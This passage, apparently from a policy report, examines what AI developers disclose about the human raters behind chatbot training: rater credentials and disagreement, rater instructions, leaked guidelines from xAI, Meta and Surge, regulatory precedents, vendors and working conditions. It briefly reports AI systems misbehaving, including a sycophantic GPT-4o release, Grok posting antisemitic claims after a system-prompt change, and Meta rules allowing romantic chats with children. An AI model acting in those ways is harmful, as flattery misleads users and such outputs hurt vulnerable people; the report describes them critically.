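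The models in that experiment were small and are now well out of date, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their size. The people judging the code had programming experience, so listing their credentials would not have revealed the problem. A disclosure rule should also cover how long raters get for each judgement. Time pressure may have eased since then for some work, such as writing rubrics, but ordinary comparisons can still be quick.

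### When experts disagree

Raters with more time and better credentials can still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use the same rubric to score 360 responses by four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each response on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Researchers commonly treat 0.40 as the minimum acceptable level.

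The three psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response could do the most damage, and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their ratings differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each gave a coherent reason for their approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised the person's cultural background.

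Averaging the ratings of experts who disagree can produce a standard that none of them holds. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 because it keeps a distressed person talking and another gives it 1 because it doesn't direct them to emergency help, the average of 3 represents neither view. "Three certified psychiatrists" would accurately describe the raters' credentials, but a reader would also need to know how much the raters agreed to tell whether different psychiatrists could have produced a different model.

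Three people are too few to show how common this is among psychiatrists. HealthBench used many more experts, and its results are less discouraging. Its physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but which physician did the grading explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so few physicians were consistently much stricter or more lenient than the rest. The format may explain some of the contrast, because HealthBench's physicians answered yes or no to one specific criterion at a time, while the psychiatrists scored broad qualities.

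Borgohain and Mariathas also found that missing information caused more disagreement than medical uncertainty did. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt was ambiguous or lacked context. When the question was clear but medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Still, a developer that wants more consistent labels might gain more from writing clearer prompts than from hiring more distinguished doctors.

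### False credentials and undeclared AI use

These figures are reliable only if raters are who they claim to be. Specialist work pays better than general rating, which gives people a reason to exaggerate their qualifications. Someone can also pass an entry test and then let another person use the account.

*Scale AI's Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google* (Inc., 2025) describes internal documents about a programme meant to supply Google with experts. According to the documents, unqualified contributors submitted gibberish, incorrect information and chatbot-written text between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI said that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. If those safeguards worked, Google may have received mostly sound data, but a count of the programme's registered "experts" would still have included unqualified people.

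Genuine experts can also hand the work to a chatbot, as some of OpenAI's contractors did before they were dismissed in 2026. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of crowdworkers asked to summarise medical abstracts used a language model. The study was small and tested writing, which is easier to delegate than a quick comparison. The result is still relevant to expert raters because they now do a lot of writing.

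If a fifth of the judgements credited to doctors came from impostors or chatbots, a reported matched share of 90% would really be 72%. Developers should therefore have to say how they verified credentials and checked for AI use, so that an auditor can check a sample. Many countries keep public registers that make it easier to verify licensed doctors and lawyers, but no register lists people with eight years of experience in marketing.

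### What the US drug regulator asks about clinicians

Medical device makers already face similar questions about the people who label their data. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what a company should submit when it wants to sell a device that uses AI. The FDA treats information about the people who label the data as part of the evidence that the device works.

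For example, a company might have three radiologists examine each of 10,000 chest X-rays and use their verdicts to train and test software that detects pneumonia. Their verdicts form what the FDA calls the reference standard, the best available account of each patient's true condition. The company should disclose:

- how many clinicians took part and what qualifications they had
- what information they saw and which grading protocol they followed
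- how it combined their verdicts, and whether they could see one another's
- how much they varied, and whether that is normal for the task

The FDA asks separately about data annotation, which could include outlining the diseased areas of a lung. It asks about the annotators' expertise, the training and instructions they received, how the company checked their consistency and settled disagreements, and what the company will do about incorrect annotations. It recommends that annotators work without knowing one another's decisions.

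These questions go well beyond the "methods and resources" in the EU's *Model Documentation Form*. Asking about variation between clinicians would also show the FDA the kind of disagreement that Jafari and colleagues measured, which a list of qualifications would not show. Most of the detail goes only to the FDA, but hospitals would get a short version, because the information supplied with the device should describe the criteria or expertise behind the reference standard.

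The FDA doesn't ask what share of items went to raters with matching expertise, and it hardly needs to for a device that does one job. Every X-ray in the example calls for the same expertise, so the number and qualifications of the radiologists cover most of what matters. But a chatbot's raters may get a question about tax law right after one about heart disease, so a regulator that copied the FDA's questions for chatbots would have to ask for the matched share too.

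The guidance is still a draft, and even the final version would not bind companies. The FDA had earlier put it on its B-list of documents to finish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has now made finalising it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

Rules for devices based on generative AI are further behind. The FDA issued a discussion paper on these devices in August 2026 and plans to draft guidance. That guidance would probably not cover most chatbots, because the FDA regulates products that their makers intend for medical purposes. A general assistant normally falls outside its rules, even if people ask it about their symptoms.

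### What platforms report about moderators

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) offers evidence of how a binding disclosure duty works in practice. The duty concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts on a social network break its rules or the law. Their work overlaps with raters' work, since X says its moderators' decisions help train its detection models.

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023), they must report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, the moderators' "qualifications and linguistic expertise", and the training and support they receive. The European Commission requires a new report at least every six months.

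X counted 1,275 moderators in a report covering April to September, from before the EU introduced a common template. X also listed the moderators' main languages and any others they could work in.

| Language | Moderators with it as their main language | Moderators with it as an additional language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | Not listed |
| German | 69 | 71 |
| French | 67 | 74 |
| Spanish | 15 | 41 |
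| Portuguese | 5 | 22 |
| Italian | 1 | 2 |
| Bulgarian | 1 | 1 |
| Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian, Polish | Not listed | 1 each |
| The 12 other official EU languages | Not listed | Not listed |

The company had a team of more than 1,200 people but listed nobody for Dutch, Swedish or Romanian. The team also handles posts from outside the EU, so even the 69 German speakers may have spent only part of their time on EU posts.

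X gave much weaker information about qualifications. The only figures it gave were for how long people had been in their current role, with 422 in their first year. Those figures add up to 1,329, 54 more than the whole team. X also said it hires people with backgrounds in fields such as law and psychology, but not how many. Article 42 doesn't define "qualifications", and a rater rule that left the word undefined would invite similar answers.

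Broad claims about language coverage can hide gaps. In the first half of 2024, TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU, but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish and only six for Estonian, according to Euronews (2024). TikTok said that it covered at least one official language of every member state, which can still be true because English is also an official language of Malta and Ireland.

The reports have had some effect. EUbusiness' *Brussels asks X for answers on content moderation* describes how the Commission formally asked X for details and internal documents in 2024, after one of X's reports showed almost 20% fewer moderators than its October 2023 report and a narrower range of languages. Without regular reports, officials might not have noticed the cuts. But disclosure has not stopped platforms from reducing their teams. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the first half of 2026, Social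 Media Today notes, about 41% fewer than two years earlier. Automated systems now make 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review, so its headcount is a weaker guide to how it moderates than it used to be. A count of human raters would likewise become less informative if AI graders took over their work.

Platforms have been difficult to compare. INACH's *Overview of the Latest DSA Transparency Reports from VLOPs* found that reports from early 2025 varied considerably in completeness. The Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, in its own comparison, still saw a lack of transparency about who moderates content. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced that platforms had filed their first reports on a common template in early 2026. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* adds that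 the template has platforms count in-house moderators separately.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* covers six companies' reports from 2023 and 2024 and compares the number of moderators with the amount of content. YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all official EU languages, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat reported none for several. The gaps affected about 8 million LinkedIn users and 7 million Snapchat users, according to The Media Leader. On X, the languages without moderators accounted for an average of 31% of posts in the countries where they are official. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic consistently had fewer moderators than English relative to the amount of content.

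Those researchers needed other data on how much people post in each language. *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that the DSA does not require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate. One Italian-speaking moderator could be enough for ten posts a day but not for 10,000, and readers can't tell from Article 42 alone which is the case. AI developers could easily fill the equivalent gap because they choose the prompts and assign them to raters. They can count how many prompts were in Italian and how many of those went to someone who speaks it.

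## Rater instructions

Even a qualified rater who speaks the right language needs to know what the developer counts as a good answer. Developers use the material they give raters to tell them, for example, whether a chatbot should soften bad news, take sides on immigration or explain how burglars work. Changing this material can change a model even if the raters stay the same.

### What raters receive

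The main guidelines are only part of what raters are told. The table gives invented examples of what they might receive for one task, judging a chatbot's replies to people who want an opinion on their poems.

| Part of the instruction set | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Guidelines | "Be honest and kind." |
| Rubric | One point for naming a weakness, three for encouraging the writer |
| Worked example | A reply that calls a weak poem "promising", marked as excellent |
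| Reference answer | An ideal reply with four sentences of praise and one of criticism |
| Reviewer's correction | "You scored this too high. The client finds it harsh." |
| AI grader's prompt | "Prefer the reply that the writer would enjoy more." |

Someone who saw only the guidelines would expect a fairly frank chatbot, but the other five entries would push it towards flattery. The developer could replace those entries with five that reward blunt criticism without changing the guidelines.

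OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but changed which aim came first when they conflicted. Raters had to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a useful but risky answer to a safer one under the first rule, and 30% do under the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the risky answer would score 1.39 higher than the safer one in the first case and 0.85 lower in the second. A reader who knew only the three aims couldn't tell which rule the raters had been given.

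### How instructions change ratings

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested the effect of detail in rater instructions. In their terms, descriptive guidelines invite raters' own opinions, and prescriptive guidelines ask raters to apply one standard. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The table shows Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

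| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition disagreed about as much as people giving their own opinions, so a regulator who obtained only that definition would have learned very little about how the group decided.

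If every post had divided raters in the same proportion, these figures would mean a split of about 85 to 15 without detailed guidelines and 97 to 3 with them. In a preference comparison, moving from the first split to the second would double the gap between the two rewards, from about 1.7 to 3.5. The experiment measured only agreement, so it shows that detailed guidelines can largely replace raters' opinions with a shared standard, but not how much the labels would differ under a different standard.

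The way a developer phrases a question can also skew ratings. Balagopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, showed people pictures of dogs, among other material. They asked some people whether a dog looked aggressive and others whether it broke a rule against aggressive dogs. People were more likely to call a dog aggressive than to say it broke the rule. Models trained on the answers about aggression found more violations than models trained on the answers about the rule.

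Coyne suggests wordings that would raise the same problem for chatbots. A developer could ask raters either whether most people would find an output offensive or whether the system should be unable to produce it. A rater could reasonably answer yes to the first question and no to the second, for example about a rude joke a user had asked for.

Worked examples in the instructions strongly influence raters who write material themselves. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 tests of language understanding that crowdworkers had helped to write. On average, 73% of the examples shared one dominant word pattern, and so did about 61% of the workers' items. In one set of questions about the length of events, all the examples used the phrase "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions.

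Some of that repetition is natural, because "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. But in two of the tests, the researchers looked at what workers wrote without any examples, and the dominant patterns were much less common. The same copying could affect rubrics. If every sample rubric a developer shows its experts penalises long answers, many of the experts' own rubrics probably will too.

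Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on items that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored 24.5% lower on other items than on items with the pattern, and the larger ones scored 8.3% lower. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about how a modern chatbot would perform.

The design of the rating screen can also affect how raters label content. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern and colleagues randomly assigned people to five versions of a screen for labelling hateful and offensive posts. The share of posts given each label differed considerably between versions, and models trained on those labels made different predictions. An auditor who wants to reconstruct what raters did would therefore need to see the screen as well as the written instructions.

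### Who interprets the instructions

Guidelines never cover every case, and the client usually decides the rest. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, collected 210 instruction documents from three platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, and interviewed 55 workers, managers and clients. Some clients warned in the instructions that workers could be banned from a task or go unpaid. Many workers were too poor to risk this, so they followed the client's categories without questioning them.

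Workers who struggled to read the instructions put them through Google Translate, and some wrote their own guides in Spanish. As a result, raters might have been following text that the client had never seen.

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), an earlier study led by Miceli, describes how questions moved up the hierarchy at two labelling companies. At the Argentine company, a rater's question went to a reviewer, then the team leader, then a quality analyst, and finally the client. One reviewer was certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, then decided she had "been wrong all along". Another client let a team choose its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, and the quality analyst tried to guess what the client would value most.

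The companies kept few records of such decisions, so an auditor who obtained the original guidelines would miss much of what raters later learned. These studies mostly cover simple, poorly paid tasks. A doctor who writes rubrics can probably argue back more easily, but the client can still reject the work.

### Published behaviour specifications

Some developers publish a description of how they want their models to behave. The best-known are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Companies are much more willing to disclose these specifications than how they collect data, but a specification is not a substitute for the rater instructions.

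In February 2023, OpenAI published some of the guidelines it gave its raters on contentious subjects. *'I can't answer that'* (Kopytoff, 2023) reports that on subjects such as racism, ChatGPT was supposed to describe people's viewpoints without judging any group as good or bad. When OpenAI released the first *Model Spec* in May 2024, it said that it had taken parts of the text from documents it had used for RLHF, and that it would use the new text to guide raters.

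A specification describes the behaviour a developer wants, while rater instructions are one tool for producing it. If users complained that ChatGPT was cold, OpenAI could tell raters to reward warmth more heavily for a few months without changing its *Model Spec*. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version of the *Model Spec* may omit details and that its models don't yet fully follow it.

Anthropic's constitution can be used more directly in training. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI grader compares outputs according to written principles in its prompt, so publishing those principles discloses part of what the grader is told. Coyne points out that the grader still has to interpret them, and draws on its earlier training to do so. Anthropic also uses human reviewers, as it confirmed to Cox (2026) for *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, and the constitution doesn't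 show what Anthropic tells them.

*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether models behave as their developers' specifications require. It turned more than 100 statements from the specifications into test prompts, gave them to 16 models from six developers, and had the developers' own models judge the answers. Even by that lenient standard, compliance fell short by up to 20%. The paper also cites the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released although its *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy.

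*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that leading models agreed only moderately on whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification. This resembles the result for the short definition of hate speech. A general text may need much more detailed guidance before different people or models apply it the same way.

These studies compare specifications with behaviour, so they don't show how closely the specifications match the rater instructions for the same models. Outsiders can't make that comparison because developers keep most of those instructions private.

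### Google's search guidelines

Schwartz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that Google has thousands of raters who help test its search and AI results. Early editions of their guidelines leaked, and since 2015 Google has published the full text, which is now about 180 pages long.

The raters score how good a page is and how well a result meets the searcher's needs. Google defines each score and gives examples with reasons. It sets a higher standard for pages on subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm.

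Publishing rater instructions lets outsiders see when policy changes. In January 2025, Google told raters to give the lowest score to pages made almost entirely of AI-generated material with little effort or originality. Website owners could read the exact rule and object to it.

Google reveals less about its system by publishing its search rater guidelines than a chatbot developer would by publishing its own. Google uses the ratings to test proposed changes to its search engine, and says they don't directly alter any page's ranking. The guidelines show what Google wants its search engine to achieve but not how it works. A chatbot's raters often produce the training signal itself, so their instructions reveal more about how the chatbot is made. Google hasn't published the equivalent guidelines for Gemini, so its rule on specialised prompts became public only through a leak.

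### What leaks have revealed

Most of what outsiders know about what chatbot raters are told also comes from leaks. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described a training document for the "tutors" who rate xAI's chatbot, Grok. In it, xAI listed ten principles, including two that few people would object to: "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge".

In one of xAI's worked examples, a reply said that racism against white people is possible, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. xAI classed this as a violation because the answer should have remained "a hard yes". In another, it rejected a reply on the US border crisis for leaving out the government's critics. Tutors had to watch for "woke ideology", and four workers felt that the training heavily favoured right-wing beliefs. xAI did not respond to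 Business Insider.

The examples don't all support that view. xAI approved a reply that called the one-drop rule, which classed anyone with a Black ancestor as Black, antiquated and simplistic. Someone could also defend the border example as a demand for balance. But readers who had seen only the ten principles could not have debated either example.

In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI had left documents from projects for Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with a link. The documents included manuals for improving Bard, Gemini's predecessor. These manuals described the chatbot's trouble with complicated questions. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly.

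Surge AI also left 83 pages of safety guidance public. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) reports that the company told workers most of its changes would let chatbots do more than before. A chatbot could tell an inoffensive joke about gay people but had to refuse to write an essay about a "gay agenda". Medical advice was always forbidden. Workers had to mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety.

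Surge replied that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. The last update was in July 2024, only a year before the report, though much of the text may have been older. Outsiders learned a lot about the rules but not whether any commercial model had been trained on them.

Another Surge document, a spreadsheet, listed websites that workers could and couldn't use when fine-tuning Claude, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*, which reposts a Business Insider story. The list allowed Harvard University and Bloomberg but not The New York Times or Reddit. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* adds that the spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it. Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that its vendor had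 made it without Anthropic's involvement. If so, Anthropic could have disclosed every instruction it had given without disclosing the spreadsheet.

The most serious case involved Meta, whose "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" Reuters obtained in August 2025. The document runs to more than 200 pages and covers what staff and contractors should accept when they build and train Meta's chatbots (Reuters, quoted in Willison 2025). Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters story carried by Global News. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

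Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. US senator Ed Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* records that Meta called their inclusion an error. By September, Business Insider had obtained newer guidelines for Meta's contractors that prohibited romantic roleplay with minors.

Even this document showed only what Meta would tolerate, not what it wanted raters to reward. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* notes that acceptable outputs weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), another senator, Josh Hawley, demanded every version of the standards, along with Meta's "evaluator guidelines".

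The instructions that Cox obtained from OpenAI in September 2026 are less alarming. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. OpenAI told them that an excellent reply is helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". It also wanted them to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Those aims fit the *Model Spec*, but a reader would need the worked examples to know how raters should distinguish appropriate warmth from sycophancy.

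OpenAI's reply dealt mainly with privacy. The company said it filters personal information out of conversations before contractors see them, but admitted that the filter can miss some. Cox had seen prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private.

### Political slant and hidden favouritism

The xAI document supports the argument that publication would expose political slant, but outsiders can also look for slant by testing the model. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) summarises an experiment in which The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. By July 2025, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third.

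Elon Musk, xAI's owner, had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward shifts were presumably unintended. A developer's instructions are therefore an unreliable guide to what its model will do, and testing Grok is a better way to learn how it answers political questions. Testing can't show whether the developer intended a slant or whether it came from the raters or the web, but the instructions can help to answer that.

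Rater instructions can also help explain a sudden change in a model's behavior. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, the text that a developer gives a model before each conversation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated it over the July 4 weekend to encourage "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Journalists could quickly point to the new instruction as a likely contributor, but they couldn't check whether xAI had also changed what it told its tutors.

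Disclosing rater instructions would be most useful for exposing favouritism that nobody suspects. If a developer told raters to mark down replies that recommend a competitor's software, an outside tester would first have to think of looking for the effect, and might then need thousands of questions about software to notice it. Someone reading the instructions would only need to find the sentence that states the rule.

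Readers could still misinterpret the instructions. A list of banned websites doesn't show whether the developer excluded a newspaper because of its politics, its quality or the risk of a copyright lawsuit. Developers would need to give reasons for rules like this, as Google does for many of its examples.

### US procurement rules

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models the US government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

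The order lets a company show its judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or "other relevant documentation". Rater instructions could count as other documentation, but a company can disclose something else instead. The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, followed with a memo in December 2025. Its minimum requirements include an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including information about training, but the memo does not specifically require rater instructions.

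This leaves an odd gap, because the order prohibits intentional bias and rater instructions are some of the best evidence of intent. A company in xAI's position could offer its public system prompt and a list of principles such as "be unbiased", and keep its worked examples private. An agency that suspected a problem could request the examples, but under the rules it would not routinely see them.

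If the gap were closed, officials with access to rater instructions could press companies to remove guidance that the administration dislikes. This is a risk because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. China's inspections of labelling rules raise the same concern in a more severe form.

### Gaming and sensitive safety rules

The best evidence that people would game published instructions comes from web search. In its published guidelines, Google tells raters to look for experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. Website owners responded by adding author biographies and other signs of expertise, whether or not their pages had improved. Google later told raters to mark down pages with made-up author profiles. It still publishes the guidelines, so it evidently considers the gaming tolerable.

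Rater instructions for chatbots would be harder for outsiders to game than Google's. Website owners write the pages that Google's raters judge, but a chatbot's outputs come from the developer's own model. A company that wanted chatbots to recommend its products could make some use of a list of preferred websites, but would gain little from knowing how raters score tone or accuracy.

Developers often hide questions with known answers among ordinary tasks to catch careless work. If disclosure included those answers, raters could pass these checks without reading the questions. Developers could avoid this by publishing test questions only after they stop using them.

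Disclosing safety rules requires more care, though some are less sensitive than they sound. Surge, for example, told workers that a chatbot should refuse to explain how the user could break into an office building but could describe in general terms how people do it. A user could discover that difference by rephrasing the question once. Other rules would be dangerous to publish. An expert judging whether an answer would help someone make a biological weapon may need a rubric listing the steps that matter, and publishing that rubric would provide some of the same help.

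A developer could publish the general rule and show the detailed rubric only to an auditor. The developer should have to justify each omission, because secrecy can protect bad safety rules as well as good ones. Meta's rules on children, for example, stayed in force until journalists saw them.

### Bland guidelines and oral instructions

Developers who had to publish their guidelines might write something harmless and give the real instructions out loud. They already give some guidance informally. As Coyne notes, OpenAI's researchers answered InstructGPT raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and Anthropic kept a Slack channel for the same purpose. Cox saw both Slack channels and written guides in the material from OpenAI's current project.

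Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that this kind of evasion would make ratings less consistent. Raters with a vague prompt and a short definition disagreed as much as raters with no standard at all. A developer that wants consistent ratings has to communicate the details somehow. It can explain them to 40 people in conversation, but with several thousand people in dozens of countries it will almost certainly have to write them down. xAI and Meta put their most contentious rules in writing even though a leak could embarrass them.

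Developers could still write less candid rules if they had to publish them. Willison understands why Meta kept its standards confidential, but calls such documents "some of the best documentation out there" of how chatbots can be expected to behave. If lawyers edited them for the public, they might become less useful to raters as well as outsiders. A developer would have less reason to soften the rules if it showed the full text to an auditor and a shorter version to the public, though it might write cautiously for an auditor too.

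A disclosure rule should cover everything a developer or its vendor uses to teach, test or correct raters, including answers in chat channels and the prompts for AI graders. If it covered only "guidelines", a developer could comply by disclosing only a document like xAI's ten principles.

An auditor could also check whether raters follow the instructions the developer hands over. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they rely on for each label, because projects normally don't keep a record of this. If raters marked down 2,000 replies for being "preachy" and the written guidelines had no rule about preaching, the auditor would know to ask where the raters had learned it. Recording a reason takes time, and a rater coached to conceal an oral rule could cite a different one. As a further check, the auditor could give the written instructions to new raters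 and see whether they rate the same replies similarly.

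## Vendor identity and working conditions

An auditor will often have to ask the vendor that hired the raters what they were told in training, or whether those described as doctors were in fact doctors. Developers rarely name their vendors, so outsiders don't know whom to ask.

### From developer to rater

A developer may employ raters itself, but more often it uses a vendor. Some vendors employ raters in an office, as Sama did in Nairobi. Others recruit freelancers through a website with a different brand name, as Scale AI does with Outlier. Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, published in October 2026 by the Austrian privacy group noyb. Vendors may also use outside recruiters and subcontractors.

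Katya, the Mercor worker whose story 凤凰网 carried, was recruited through a chain like this. She saw a LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles, which offered copywriting work from $45 an hour and sent her to Mercor's website. An AI interviewer named Melvin asked about her CV. Mercor then required her to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She knew the names of the recruiter and the vendor, but not whose model she was training.

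Confidentiality agreements commonly stop raters from discussing their projects, and code names can stop them from learning who the client is. Scale AI's programme for Google was called Bulba Experts, and the OpenAI project that Cox described was called Project Lily. A rater who breaks the agreement to talk to a journalist risks losing the work, and has much less to reveal if they know only a code name. Raters who don't know the client also can't complain to the developer about unpaid hours, or turn down work for a client they object to.

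Raters who know that a reply came from their employer's client may score it more generously, which is a good reason to hide the client's identity while they are rating. But this doesn't justify hiding the vendor's name from a regulator, or from the public once the work is over.

### Who the vendors work for

The table lists some of the main vendors and the developers that press reports, complaints or the companies themselves have linked to them.

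| Vendor | How it finds or employs raters | Developers linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Freelancers on Outlier | Meta, OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA |
| Surge AI | Freelancers on DataAnnotation and other sites | Anthropic |
| Mercor | Professionals, partly through outside recruiters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta |
| GlobalLogic | Its own employees and subcontractors' workers | Google |
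| Sama (in liquidation) | Employees in Nairobi | OpenAI until 2022, Meta until 2026 |

Turing, Invisible Technologies and Handshake also supply expert raters to AI companies.

Lists like this go out of date quickly. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was phasing out its work with Scale AI, and Google was reportedly planning to leave too. Yet noyb named both as customers in October 2026. In early December, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) described the team losing jobs as one that serves labs including OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't tell whether the two companies kept or resumed some work with Scale AI or the later accounts repeat old client lists. A developer could settle the matter by publishing each vendor's name, the dates of the work and the kind of task. The disclosure should include subcontractors, because the company named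 on the main contract may not be the one that hired or trained the raters.

### Pay and location

Anyone who knows a vendor's name can look up existing records, such as its job adverts. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. Adverts show the pay a vendor offers to attract people, but not what its raters earn over a month that includes unpaid waiting.

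The price a developer pays a vendor is an even poorer guide to working conditions. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Billy Perrigo's January 2023 article in TIME, reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama said the fee also covered its other costs, including buildings, benefits and managers. About three dozen people labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect such material. They weren't comparing chatbot replies, so the case is evidence about conditions at an AI vendor but not about how raters compare replies.

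Subcontracting can also mean different pay for the same work. *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (Varsha Bansal, WIRED, 2025) reported that GlobalLogic paid its own specialist raters $28 to $32 an hour, while those who came through subcontractors earned $18 to $22. A developer that disclosed only GlobalLogic's direct rate would have overstated what many of its raters earned.

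Surveys give a broader picture, but their samples are weak. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. It also describes unpaid training, time spent waiting for tasks and sudden loss of access to work. The sample of US raters was not random, and a union's survey is likely to attract people with grievances. A better survey would need a list of raters to sample from, which only vendors have. If developers named their vendors, researchers would at least know which workforces to study and could compare their conditions.

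A vendor's records can be wrong about where its raters are. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts. If someone elsewhere buys a German rater's account, the vendor may count that person as a German speaker in Germany. The developer would then repeat the error in its disclosures about location, language and credentials. If the developer also had to name the vendor, an auditor would know to check this workforce, though the name alone wouldn't reveal fraud in a particular project.

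### Labour disputes and monitoring

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* notes that outsourcing companies in the AI industry face accusations of underpayment and wage theft. These accusations are hard to connect to a particular model unless the developer has named the vendor. In the GlobalLogic dispute, where more than 200 contractors lost their jobs, people already knew that the work was for Google. Google responded that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. That may be legally correct, but reporters could ask Google about its standards for suppliers only because they knew it was the client.

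In October 2026, noyb filed five complaints with privacy regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria, alleging that Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks workers invasively and requires biometric identity checks for them to earn money. Scale AI rejects this, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). As of early November, no regulator had found wrongdoing.

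Identity checks also help catch people using bought accounts. A rule requiring developers to prove their raters' qualifications could therefore lead vendors to monitor raters more closely. Checking a medical licence once is much less intrusive than watching a doctor's screen all day, so a regulator that wanted verified credentials would have to specify the kind of verification it expected.

### Security

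Vendors hold raters' personal data as well as clients' material, so a breach at one vendor can affect several developers. Mercor told its raters in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and had downloaded personal information. The intruder got in through malware planted in LiteLLM, an open-source software package. Mercor first emailed raters about the incident in early April, then sent the notice on 25 June after working out whose data was involved.

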